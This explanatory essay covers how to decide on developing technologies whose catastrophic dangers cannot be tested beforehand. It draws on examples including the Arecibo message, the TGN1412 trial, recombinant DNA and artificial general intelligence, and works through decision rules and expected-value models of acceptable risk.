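# Deciding whether to develop a technology whose dangers cannot be tested in advance

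## Why some dangers cannot be tested beforehand

Most new technologies go through trials before many people depend on them. Engineers run a prototype of a new jet engine, and drug companies give a new compound to a few volunteers before doctors prescribe it widely. But some technologies that promise large benefits might also cause a catastrophe, and a trial cannot safely show whether they would, either because the trial is itself the dangerous act or because the harm would appear only at large scale, after long use or in very rare cases. Whoever controls such a technology has to choose whether to proceed (develop or use it) or refrain without the evidence that a trial would normally supply.

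In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) defines a "great downside dilemma" as a choice about whether human civilization should take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it succeeds but cause a catastrophe that could end civilization if it fails. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. He guesses that most readers would refuse, but someone who is broke, has an illness he cannot afford to cure and may not live many more years might accept. The answer therefore depends partly on how bad life is without the gamble, and Baum thinks the same is true for civilization.

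An untestable danger is a possible harm that no affordable and harmless trial can confirm or rule out before people use the technology. In this respect it is harder to judge than Russian roulette, where the player knows the odds are one in six and could open the cylinder to check.

### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown outcomes

A Russian roulette player with one bullet in six chambers faces risk, because he knows the possible outcomes and can put a sound probability on each. If a stranger loaded the gun and the player has no idea how many bullets went in, he faces deep uncertainty. He still knows what can happen, but he has no well-founded probabilities. A person who picks up the revolver without knowing that it is a weapon faces ignorance, because he does not even know that the worst outcome is possible.

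Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, draws these distinctions by asking separately how well people know the outcomes and how well they know the probabilities. He calls the middle state "uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" more broadly, to include disagreement about how a system works and which outcomes are desirable. The distinctions matter because regulators can miss dangers when they treat deep uncertainty or ignorance as risk. Stirling's examples include ozone depletion, where people outside formal risk assessment noticed the early warnings first.

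Some philosophers think the boundary between risk and deep uncertainty makes no practical difference. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarizes Dominic Roser's argument that policy-makers almost always have some subjective probability, and that they should use it if it is the best they have, however poorly supported it is. If he is right, deep uncertainty is risk with weak probability estimates. That would change how people should decide about an untestable danger, but it would not make the danger testable.

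A choice is irreversible if nobody can undo it once the results are known. A catastrophe is a harm so large that nobody can repair it, and it may end the decision-maker's ability to choose again. A choice can be irreversible without being catastrophic. For example, nobody can take back a radio message once it leaves the antenna, even if it never reaches anyone and so does no harm.

### When the trial is the exposure

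In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Baum counts this as a great downside dilemma. Some people expect that contact with an extraterrestrial civilization would bring scientific knowledge or even solutions to human problems, while others expect enslavement or death, and nobody has experience that could settle the question. The probability of contact may be very low, though Baum grants that this is debatable. But the only way to test whether sending messages is safe is to send one and wait for a reply, and the earliest possible reply to the Arecibo message would arrive in about 50,000 years.

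Scaling the trial down does not help, because a trial weak enough to be safe reveals little about the danger of a stronger one. Baum worked on a risk analysis for Lone Signal, a project to send messages to extraterrestrials that helped fund the work. It found no significant risk, because the transmitter was no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak into space. For the same reason, the project's transmissions could reveal little about the danger of stronger ones. Physicists who worried that the first atomic test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere faced the same problem.

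### When the harm is too rare for any sample

Even if a technology can be tested harmlessly many times and never fails, the tests only put an upper limit on its failure rate. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 per cent, so n trials without a failure rule out such a rate at that level of confidence, but not any lower rate.

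Medical researchers use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that nobody has yet seen. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without an event put the limit at one in a hundred, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million such trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero observed events that a treatment does no harm, and advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked.

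Using the rule to test for a catastrophe could cause the catastrophe. If every trial carries the full danger and the true rate is one in a million, a programme of three million trials has about a 95 per cent chance of causing it. Even a bound of one in a million per use may not be low enough, because at exactly that rate a million uses have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

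The numbers needed grow faster still when the harm is a small increase in something that happens naturally. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the genetic effect of weak radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies had accepted, raises the rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg reported that detecting this increase directly at 95 per cent confidence would take about 8 billion mice. At 60 per cent confidence, it would still take 195 million.

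These figures are consistent with each other if the experiment compares equal groups of exposed and unexposed animals, and if about 5 mice in 100,000 show a natural mutation of the kind being counted. The number of animals needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. Weinberg also considered a dose of 5 rem, about 33 times larger. The same arithmetic gives between 7 and 8 million mice for that dose, and he gives about 10 million. If anything the totals are too low, since at the smaller dose an experiment of the stated size would miss a real increase of half a per cent about half the time. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the geneticist William Russell used over 2 million mice in his radiation studies, and no one is likely to approach that number again.

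Weinberg's second example was the nuclear reactor. Engineers could estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident from the failure rates of the parts, and put it at about one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that figure directly, he wrote, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if no accident occurred, the test would only show, by the rule of three, that the rate is below three in ten million. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take three times as long.

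### When the harm comes with scale or delay

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, stated in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the automobile. In 1908 a different design would have been easy to introduce, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol, and a trial with a few hundred vehicles would not have revealed the pollution. Today the effects are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

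Some dangers are also impractical to test for beforehand because they take too long to appear. Weinberg observed that a large dam or bridge may be used for a hundred years, so even if engineers built a full-scale prototype, it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting on the next one.

Baum describes how stratospheric geoengineering could lead to a delayed catastrophe. The technology would cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without the particles, harming people already struggling with the first disaster. A field trial lasting a year or two would include neither the long build-up of greenhouse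 gases nor the unrelated disaster that this outcome requires.

Collingridge's dilemma is easy to overstate. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but far from absolute. Many new machines cause damage through flows of material and energy that scientists already understand, and regulators have often managed to control the damage after a technology has spread. Cars, for example, became cleaner after millions of dirty ones were already in use. Croy makes the related objection that foresight is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the automobile. He also doubts Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

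Both objections weaken the dilemma for ordinary pollution. They weaken it much less for catastrophe because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* itself says, late control succeeds only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

### When the technology changes after the test

A trial is evidence about the version that was tested. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls early technologies "labile". Their form is still unsettled, and their effects become evident only as firms build them into products and deploy them at scale, while people and institutions adjust their behaviour around them. Reactors are a fairly mild example. Operators learn a good deal about how a standard design fails by running it for years, but a significant innovation alters several paths to failure at once, in ways that interact, and analysts cannot work them all out in advance.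 The old design's clean record then counts for less, because some of the n trials in the rule of three no longer belong in the sample.

Artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason across many domains as people do, would be the extreme case if an argument Baum reports is correct. According to this argument, such a system could design a more intelligent one, which would design another, until the result was far more capable than any human. Developers could then learn little about the last system by testing the first. Baum notes that experts disagree widely about whether and when anything like this will happen.

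### What an ordinary trial can do

A drug's first trial in humans can go very badly and still serve its purpose. TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero developed against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, worked by strongly activating T cells, which are part of the immune system. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received it at about the same time. A review titled *TGN1412* describes severe reactions within minutes of the first infusion, as the activated cells released large amounts of signalling proteins. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, and all survived. *Living in LALA land?*, a later paper on antibody design, reports that some suffered permanent injury.

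The animal tests had not predicted what happened in the trial. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* attributes the failure to a difference between monkey and human T cells that nobody knew about in 2006. The review of the trial is more critical. It says that a low-level release of the same proteins in the monkeys should have prompted more caution, and that too few laboratory tests were done on human cells.

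Even so, the trial revealed the danger within a day, before any patient had a prescription, though it injured six people. Scientists took another six years to work out the mechanism, but nobody needed that explanation in order to stop. If the investigators had dosed the volunteers one at a time, with a pause after each, probably only one would have been injured. An expert group under Gordon Duff made recommendations that considerably influenced later first trials in humans.

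The London trial helps clarify what "harmless" means in the definition of an untestable danger. It harmed the volunteers, but it could not have harmed the public at large, and everyone else was still free to choose afterwards. The Arecibo message had no trial of this kind.

Novelty alone does not make a danger untestable. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* defines an experimental technology as a new one with little operating experience, whose benefits and risks are therefore uncertain. A new jet engine fits that definition, but engineers deal with most of its faults on the prototype or the early production models. A harm can also be large and already known. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that coal-fired electricity was causing 13,200 deaths a year in the United States in 2010. Deciding what to do about those deaths is hard, but it does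 not involve an untestable danger. The danger in Weinberg's mouse example is untestable, but a half-per-cent increase in mutations is not catastrophic, and regulators can tighten a radiation limit later. The hardest decisions are about dangers that are both untestable and potentially catastrophic. Baum thinks that several ambitious technologies, including fusion power and space colonization, do not pose such dangers to any significant extent.

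Some dangers may also become testable as knowledge grows. A letter in *Minerva* with the same title as Weinberg's paper there, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. A cheaper way of finding mutations might make the mouse question answerable, but the Arecibo question cannot be answered until the message arrives.

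## The two arguments: "it may be safe" and "we could refrain"

People who want to proceed with a technology despite an untestable danger often point out that it may turn out to be safe. People who want to refrain answer that it may also turn out to be catastrophic, and that nobody has to use it. Both sides can be right about this and still disagree about what to do. Written out in full, the argument for proceeding is:

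1. If the technology is safe, using it will bring a large benefit.
2. The technology may be safe.
3. Therefore, it is permissible to proceed.

The argument for refraining is:

1. If the technology is harmful, using it will cause a catastrophe.
2. The technology may be harmful.
3. We could refrain, and then there would be no catastrophe.
4. Therefore, we should refrain.

Neither conclusion follows, because claims about what is possible don't establish what people may or must do. The argument for proceeding also needs the principle that people may do anything that might bring a large benefit, which would allow Russian roulette for a million dollars with five bullets in the gun. The argument for refraining needs the principle that people should avoid anything that might cause a catastrophe. This sounds more sensible, but it would forbid much more than one new technology.

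The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls both kinds of reasoning "mere possibility arguments". He writes about nanotechnology, but arguments of this form also apply elsewhere, and he thinks some are reasonable. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. If someone warns him that it might be loaded, he should heed the warning even though nobody has any reason to think it is, because he would give up only a moment's fun. Hansson is much less persuaded by the argument that research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ should stop because toxic effects might appear after many years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, and patients would miss out on that benefit if the research stopped.

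### Three senses of "may"

"The technology may be harmful" can mean three different things:

- **Not ruled out:** everything people know is consistent with the harm, so its probability is above zero. It could still be one in a trillion.
- **Not improbable:** the harm is likely enough to matter in an ordinary decision.
- **Not yet shown false:** nobody has produced the proof or observation that would exclude the harm, perhaps because nobody has looked.

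A danger that nobody has disproved may still be unreal. Known facts may already rule it out without anyone having worked through what they imply, or it may be unreal for reasons that nobody knows yet. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater might grow by converting ordinary water, and so destroy all life on Earth. Soon afterwards, scientists showed that polywater does not exist. Hansson points out that if they had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the original experiments, and we might still not know that polywater isn't real.

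Only "not improbable" is a claim about how large the probability is. Someone can easily defend "may" in one of the weaker senses and then draw a conclusion that needs the stronger one. This is a particular risk with untestable dangers, because both "it is safe" and "it is harmful" can go a very long time without being shown false.

In *Epistemic possibility*, Huemer (2007) suggests that when people judge something to be possible, they are judging that it deserves further inquiry. On this view, "it may be harmful" is a good reason to investigate a technology but not enough to justify prohibiting it.

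### The payoff table and the break-even probability

Let B be the benefit of the technology if it is safe, and L the loss if it is harmful, with both measured on the same scale. Let refraining count as 0 in either case. The choice then looks like this:

| | The technology is safe | The technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | B | −L |
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* advises choosing an option that dominates all the others, if there is one. Applying this rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Neither option dominates here, because proceeding is better by B if the technology is safe and refraining is better by L if it is harmful.

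If p is the probability that the technology is harmful, the expected value of proceeding is (1 − p)B − pL, which equals B − p(B + L). The expected value of refraining is 0. The two are equal when

p* = B/(B + L).

This is the break-even probability. Below it, proceeding has the higher expected value, and above it, refraining does.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| L = 10B | 1/11, or about 9 per cent |
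| L = 1,000B | 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent |
| L = 1,000,000B | about one in a million |

When L is much larger than B, p* is close to B/L, so a loss ten times larger makes the tolerable probability about ten times smaller.

The formula also shows how little the two arguments establish. If "may" means only "not ruled out", then "it may be safe" means that p is below 1, and "it may be harmful" means that p is above 0. Suppose L is 1,000B, and one expert puts p at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent. Both accept that the technology may be safe and that it may be harmful. But if they choose by expected value, the first should refrain and the second should proceed.

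A large enough benefit can also make p* very high. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence that has even odds of killing everyone or doubling the number of people, with life just as good as before. Measured in people, B equals L, so p* is 50 per cent and launching the machine leaves the population unchanged on average. If success would multiply the population by ten, B would be 9L and p* would be 90 per cent. Baum asks whether humanity would then want to launch the machine, but does not answer.

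### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases of deep uncertainty, where nobody has a well-founded value for p. They call such a choice a "game against nature", because the result depends on facts that no opponent controls. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared various rules by means of axioms, or general conditions that a rule might satisfy. Four common rules give these results for the table of B and L:

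| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | Best outcomes: B and 0 | Proceed |
| Maximin | Worst outcomes: −L and 0 | Refrain |
| Minimax regret | Largest regrets: L for proceeding, B for refraining | Refrain if L is greater than B |
| Equal probabilities | Averages: (B − L)/2 and 0 | Refrain if L is greater than B |

Regret here means the difference between what a person gets and the best they could have got, given how things turned out. Someone who proceeds with a harmful technology has a regret of L, and someone who refrains from a safe one has a regret of B.

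Someone who argues only that "it may be safe" is tacitly using maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Their conclusion would be the same however large L was. Arguing only that "it may be catastrophic, and we could refrain" tacitly uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the size of B makes no difference. Maximin would require us to refrain even if L were trivial, which is why its defenders usually restrict it to special conditions.

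Hansson cites the view that maximax is hard to justify because it reflects wishful thinking. Maximin has a more respectable origin. John von Neumann proposed it as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and Abraham Wald later extended it to games against nature. Expecting the worst makes sense against an opponent who is trying to cause it, but nature is not trying to make an untested technology fail.

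Minimax regret and equal probabilities agree here, and both favour refraining whenever the loss is larger than the benefit. But the rule of equal probabilities depends on how the possibilities are divided. Hansson shows this with the weather. If the possibilities are rain and no rain, each gets a probability of one half, but if rain is split into light and heavy, the probability of no rain falls to one third. Similarly, suppose L is 10B and an analyst lists eleven ways for the technology to be safe and one way for it to be harmful. The probability of harm falls from 1/2 to 1/12, which is below the break-even value of 1/11, so the rule now favours proceeding even though the technology is the same.

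Even the cautious rules can disagree when there are more than two options. Hansson gives an example with three methods of storing nuclear waste:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The rock stays stable** | −1 | 0 | −20 |
| **A geological catastrophe occurs** | −100 | −700 | −50 |
| **People break into the store** | −100 | −900 | −110 |

Method 2 is best under maximax, because only that method can achieve 0. Method 1 is best under maximin, because its worst outcome, −100, is the least bad. Method 3 is best under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 20, compared with 50 for method 1 and 800 for method 2. So two people who both want to be careful could choose different methods.

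A compromise between maximin and maximax gives a weight α to the worst outcome and 1 − α to the best. In the table of B and L, proceeding scores higher than refraining if α is less than B/(B + L). This is the same expression as p*, but α measures pessimism rather than probability. If L is 1,000B, anyone who gives the worst outcome a weight of more than about 0.1 per cent should refrain.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks all the rules for deciding without probabilities are terrible, and that this partly explains why a rational person can always assign probabilities. If he is right, both sides should estimate p, however roughly.

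### The doomsday argument about recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria such as *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some people feared that an experiment might accidentally produce a deadly strain that humans had no natural defence against. *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (Stich 1978) examines the argument that this possibility alone justified a total ban. Stich calls it the "doomsday scenario" argument and shows that people did make it. An American trade union spokesman, for example, said that if such a scenario had even the smallest possibility of occurring, people must assume that it would.

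Stich accepts that even a low-risk experiment might end in catastrophe, but he rejects the unstated principle that people should prohibit every activity that might do so. The next compound a chemist makes might be an uncontainable carcinogen far more dangerous than plutonium. An experiment in artificial pollination might produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest ten years later. The principle would therefore forbid almost all scientific research and many everyday activities.

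Stich also argues that refraining might lead to disaster, and he compares the doomsday argument to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even if God probably does not exist, people should believe in him, because unbelievers risk an eternity in hell. But there might instead be a jealous god who damns only Christians, so believers risk hell too. Similarly, a change in climate might threaten a famine that people could prevent only by quickly altering the genes of crops, and if they had banned the research, they would not know how. A principle that forbids any option that might lead to catastrophe would then forbid both the research and the ban.

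The table of B and L shows where the doomsday argument goes wrong. If L were infinite, p* would be zero, and any chance of harm would rule out proceeding. But refraining would also have an infinite expected loss if it had any chance of ending equally badly. If L is finite, however large, p* is above zero and the probabilities still matter.

The best reply to Stich is that two catastrophes do not cancel out merely because neither has a probability of zero. Hansson does not discuss Stich, but two of his tests help make this reply precise. The test of alternative effects is whether the same technology might have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, implants that might let someone control another person's behaviour might also let disabled people regain control of their bodies. The test of alternative causes is whether an equally serious harm is just as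 plausible without the technology. Hansson thinks the fear that nanotechnology will widen inequality fails this test, because any useful new technology might do the same.

Stich's famine is a possible harm of refraining, so it falls under the test of alternative causes. It defeats the doomsday argument only if it is at least as plausible as the deadly bacterium and at least as bad. Stich says that both have a probability above zero, but he does not compare them. In a footnote, Hansson anticipates the objection that comparing plausibility is just comparing probabilities under another name. He says that two possibilities also count as balanced if nobody can tell which is more plausible.

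In his earlier work, Hansson lists four things to consider when deciding whether an unknown danger deserves attention: whether one option is more uncertain than the other, whether the technology is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system in balance. Raising government pensions might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might not raising them. But introducing a new species of earthworm that displaces the common one is much more uncertain than leaving the soil alone. A new bacterium that can multiply and spread is more like the earthworm than the pensions, so someone could worry about recombinant DNA without having to oppose all research.

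This reply saves only a weaker version of the doomsday argument. It gives people a reason to take the bacterium more seriously than Stich's weed or carcinogen, but it does not show that p is greater than p*.

Stich takes more seriously a milder principle, under which people should not allow an activity to continue unless they know "with considerable assurance" that disaster is very improbable. Most ordinary research could probably pass this test. However, Stich notes that the principle takes no account of benefits. The limit on p is the same whether the technology would cure cancer or produce a slightly better deodorant, whereas p* is higher when the benefit is larger.

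Stich thinks scientists may be able to provide some of this assurance. For an epidemic to occur, an experiment must create a dangerous bacterium, which must then escape, survive in nature, and compete successfully with other microorganisms. Scientists can measure the chance of escape and the chance of survival after an escape fairly directly, and the chance of an epidemic cannot be greater than the product of the two. If each were one in a thousand, the chance of an epidemic would be at most one in a million. But this covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and Stich admits that no data would help much in estimating the others.

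### Who could refrain, and for how long

"We could refrain" also has several meanings. It can mean that one actor can decline, as when a laboratory decides not to run an experiment. It can mean that all the actors able to use the technology can decline at the same time, or that they can all keep declining for as long as the technology is within reach.

The argument for refraining is that if we refrain, there will be no catastrophe. If many actors could use the technology, this is true only if all of them keep refraining. But people usually have evidence only that one actor can refrain, which is much easier to show. Even if the chance that someone proceeds is only 1 per cent a year, the chance that everyone refrains for a century is about 37 per cent. Whether all the actors can refrain depends largely on what each expects the others to do.

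Stich is fairly optimistic about restraint. Some people who wanted to stop recombinant DNA research feared that a future tyrant would use the knowledge to breed a class of obedient workers. Stich replies that people have long known that animal breeding methods would work on humans, but society does not breed people like dairy cattle. He concludes that people do not inevitably do whatever technology makes possible. This is some evidence that restraint can last, but most people don't want anything that breeding humans like cattle would offer. A technology with a large B is much more tempting. Stich makes a similar point against those who want a ban because they do not trust institutions to prevent misuse. If institutions cannot stop plainly abhorrent uses, they are even less likely to stop research that promises major gains.

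Refraining may also require people to give up more than the dangerous technology itself. Baum contrasts nuclear weapons, which require exotic materials, with artificial general intelligence, which he thinks people could develop on any sufficiently powerful computer. To reliably prevent its development, people might have to give up some of the hardware and software that would make it possible. He doubts this would be easy, since these technologies were already everywhere when he wrote in 2014, and he asks whether humanity would be willing to sacrifice much of its computing to prevent a catastrophe. If refraining requires that sacrifice, refraining should have a value below 0 in the table.

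### When refraining has dangers of its own

Refraining may also leave people exposed to a different catastrophe. Suppose that if people refrain, there is a probability q that another disaster, also with a loss of L, will occur, and that the technology would prevent this disaster if it is safe. The expected value of refraining is then −qL instead of 0, and the break-even probability rises from p* to

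q + (1 − q)p*.

If L is 1,000B and q is 1 per cent, people who choose by expected value should proceed as long as p is below about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the 0.1 per cent limit that applied when refraining was safe. Baum gives a more extreme example, in which an artificial general intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else if the machine is not built. If the machine removed all the other threats when it worked, proceeding would have the higher expected value, though Baum again leaves the question open.

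The argument that the world is dangerous anyway depends heavily on whether the technology would remove the other danger. If it would do nothing about that danger, and the other disaster would also wipe out the benefit, the break-even probability returns to p*.

Maximin no longer favours refraining in this case either. The worst outcome is −L for both options, so they tie. A variant called leximin breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, and so on until they differ. Here it favours proceeding, because the non-catastrophic outcomes are worth B if people proceed and 0 if they refrain.

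Counting refraining as 0 can also affect the answer for people who think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to do good. Stich shares this view in many cases, but he points out that what counts as causing harm depends on what would normally happen. If research would normally continue, a ban harms the people whom the research would have saved. If it would not, a ban harms nobody, but allowing the research harms anyone it makes ill.

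Suppose L is 10 times B and harms count twice as much as benefits. The break-even probability is about 4.8 per cent if refraining is normal and about 16.7 per cent if proceeding is normal. Stich concludes that without a theory of what counts as normal, such principles cannot be clearly applied to recombinant DNA. Ordinary expected value avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between the two options.

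Refraining may still be safer than proceeding. Baum thinks it quite plausible that civilization could survive the worst harms of ordinary global warming but would collapse if stratospheric geoengineering suddenly stopped. In that case, he argues, it may be best to do without geoengineering however painful the warming becomes, because the long-term survival of civilization matters so much.

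## Weighing the odds: the case for expected value

Baum thinks this may hold however unlikely a sudden halt is. People who decide by expected value can't accept that, because severe warming might also bring down civilization. People can't cool themselves by sweating above a wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) of 35°C, and Baum cites scenarios in which much of the world's land would sometimes pass that limit. If a sudden halt had a one-in-a-trillion chance and a collapse from heat a one-in-a-hundred chance, refraining would be the more dangerous choice. People therefore need at least a rough probability for each catastrophe to know which choice is more dangerous.

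### Every choice implies some odds

If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the benefit of the technology, proceeding has the higher expected value only when the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.1 per cent. A government that permits the technology acts as if the probability is below that threshold, and one that bans it acts as if the probability is above it. A government that does not state a probability still has to choose, and nobody else can check whether its decision makes sense.

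Someone who follows maximin could reply that he has no odds in mind, since he would ban the technology at any probability above zero. That answer is fair for a single decision, but few regulators ban everything that might be catastrophic. Suppose two technologies have the same benefit and the same possible loss, and a regulator permits the one with a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe but bans the one with a 0.01 per cent chance, perhaps because the second sounds more frightening. If he swapped the two decisions, the public would get the same benefit at a fifth of the risk. He is much more likely to notice this if he has written the probabilities down.

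Rough probabilities also preserve information that a worst-case assumption discards. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each examined in only one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, while the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about anything unproven would have to control both equally strictly. Tomasik admits that probabilities such as 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second are somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks treating both as certain to cause cancer is even more arbitrary.

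Weighing expected value does not always favour proceeding. Tomasik himself recommends great caution with molecular nanotechnology. He argues that if it works, people can have it for billions of years, so they lose little by developing it slowly.

### Even odds on the human race

Baum's gamble would either double the human population or end it. If the odds shift from even to 51 per cent for doubling and 49 per cent for extinction, the expected population is 2 per cent higher than today's, so someone who wants as many people as possible on average should launch the machine.

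The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, and that they might refuse even with an extra $10,000 for winning. Refusing can be rational, because the added years may be worth less to them than the years they already expect. Expected value can account for this by counting how much each outcome is worth instead of adding up years or people.

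In Baum's other case, launching the machine raises humanity's chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent. If success also doubled the population, the expected population would be 100 per cent of today's with the machine and 40 per cent without it. However, these percentages don't account for when the deaths would happen. If a failed launch would kill everyone tomorrow and the other disasters would strike in eighty years, most people now alive could live out their lives without the launch.

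### How a small yearly danger adds up

Suppose an existing danger has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of ending civilization, and a new technology would remove it. Without the technology, the chance of surviving a century is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the technology carries a one-time risk of 10 per cent, the chance of surviving with it is 90 per cent. Proceeding is therefore safer over the century, even though the one-time risk is fifty times the yearly one.

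Waiting a while may be better still. If ten years of safety work would halve the one-time risk, civilization would have a 98 per cent chance of getting through those ten years and then a 95 per cent chance of surviving the launch.

| Choice | Chance of surviving the century |
|---|---|
| Refrain | 82 per cent |
| Proceed now | 90 per cent |
| Proceed after ten years | 93 per cent |

If further work kept halving the risk every ten years, the best time to launch would be after about 18 years, when the one-time risk had fallen to about 2.8 per cent. Each further year of waiting would add more danger than it removed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports a similar finding for advanced AI. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

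Whether proceeding now is safer than refraining depends heavily on the assumptions. The existing danger takes about 53 years to add up to 10 per cent, so over a shorter period refraining is safer. The yearly figure also matters a great deal. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent a year for nuclear war, or roughly 10 to 63 per cent over a century, though a nuclear war would not necessarily end civilization. If the technology removed only half of the existing danger, proceeding now would give about an 81 per cent chance of surviving the century, slightly worse than refraining.

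### How much is more wealth worth?

So far the only benefit considered has been survival. If the technology would also make people richer, the acceptable risk depends on how much they value additional wealth once they are fairly comfortable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out the acceptable risk for an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone.

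Economists use utility to measure how much people benefit from the goods and services they consume. Utility is curved if each extra dollar of consumption adds less than the one before. In Jones's model, γ (gamma) sets how curved utility is. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility stays below a ceiling however much consumption grows.

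In Jones's simpler model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it makes sense to start running the AI. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

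When γ is 1, this takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 per cent instead, the loss is 12 per cent from the beginning, and nobody should start.

In a second model, people face the whole extinction risk at once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk they should accept, assuming that consumption would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year:

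| Benefit if the AI is safe | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 per cent a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 per cent is easy to check. When γ is 2, Jones's figures give present life a utility of 6, on a scale where death is 0 and the ceiling is 7. Going straight from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14 per cent. But once he discounts the future, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

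Longer lives make a much bigger difference than greater wealth because their value isn't capped in the same way. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and the AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting the future should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Baum's first gamble works the same way, but with more births instead of longer lives.

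Caring more about the future can therefore either raise or lower the acceptable risk. If the AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy more that matters. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent.

The model also suggests that people who believe the same odds will disagree about whether to take the risk. An extra dollar is worth more to the poor, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble than the rich, much like Baum's broke and sick roulette player. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it that way could lower the risk he finds acceptable.

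### Paying to reduce the danger

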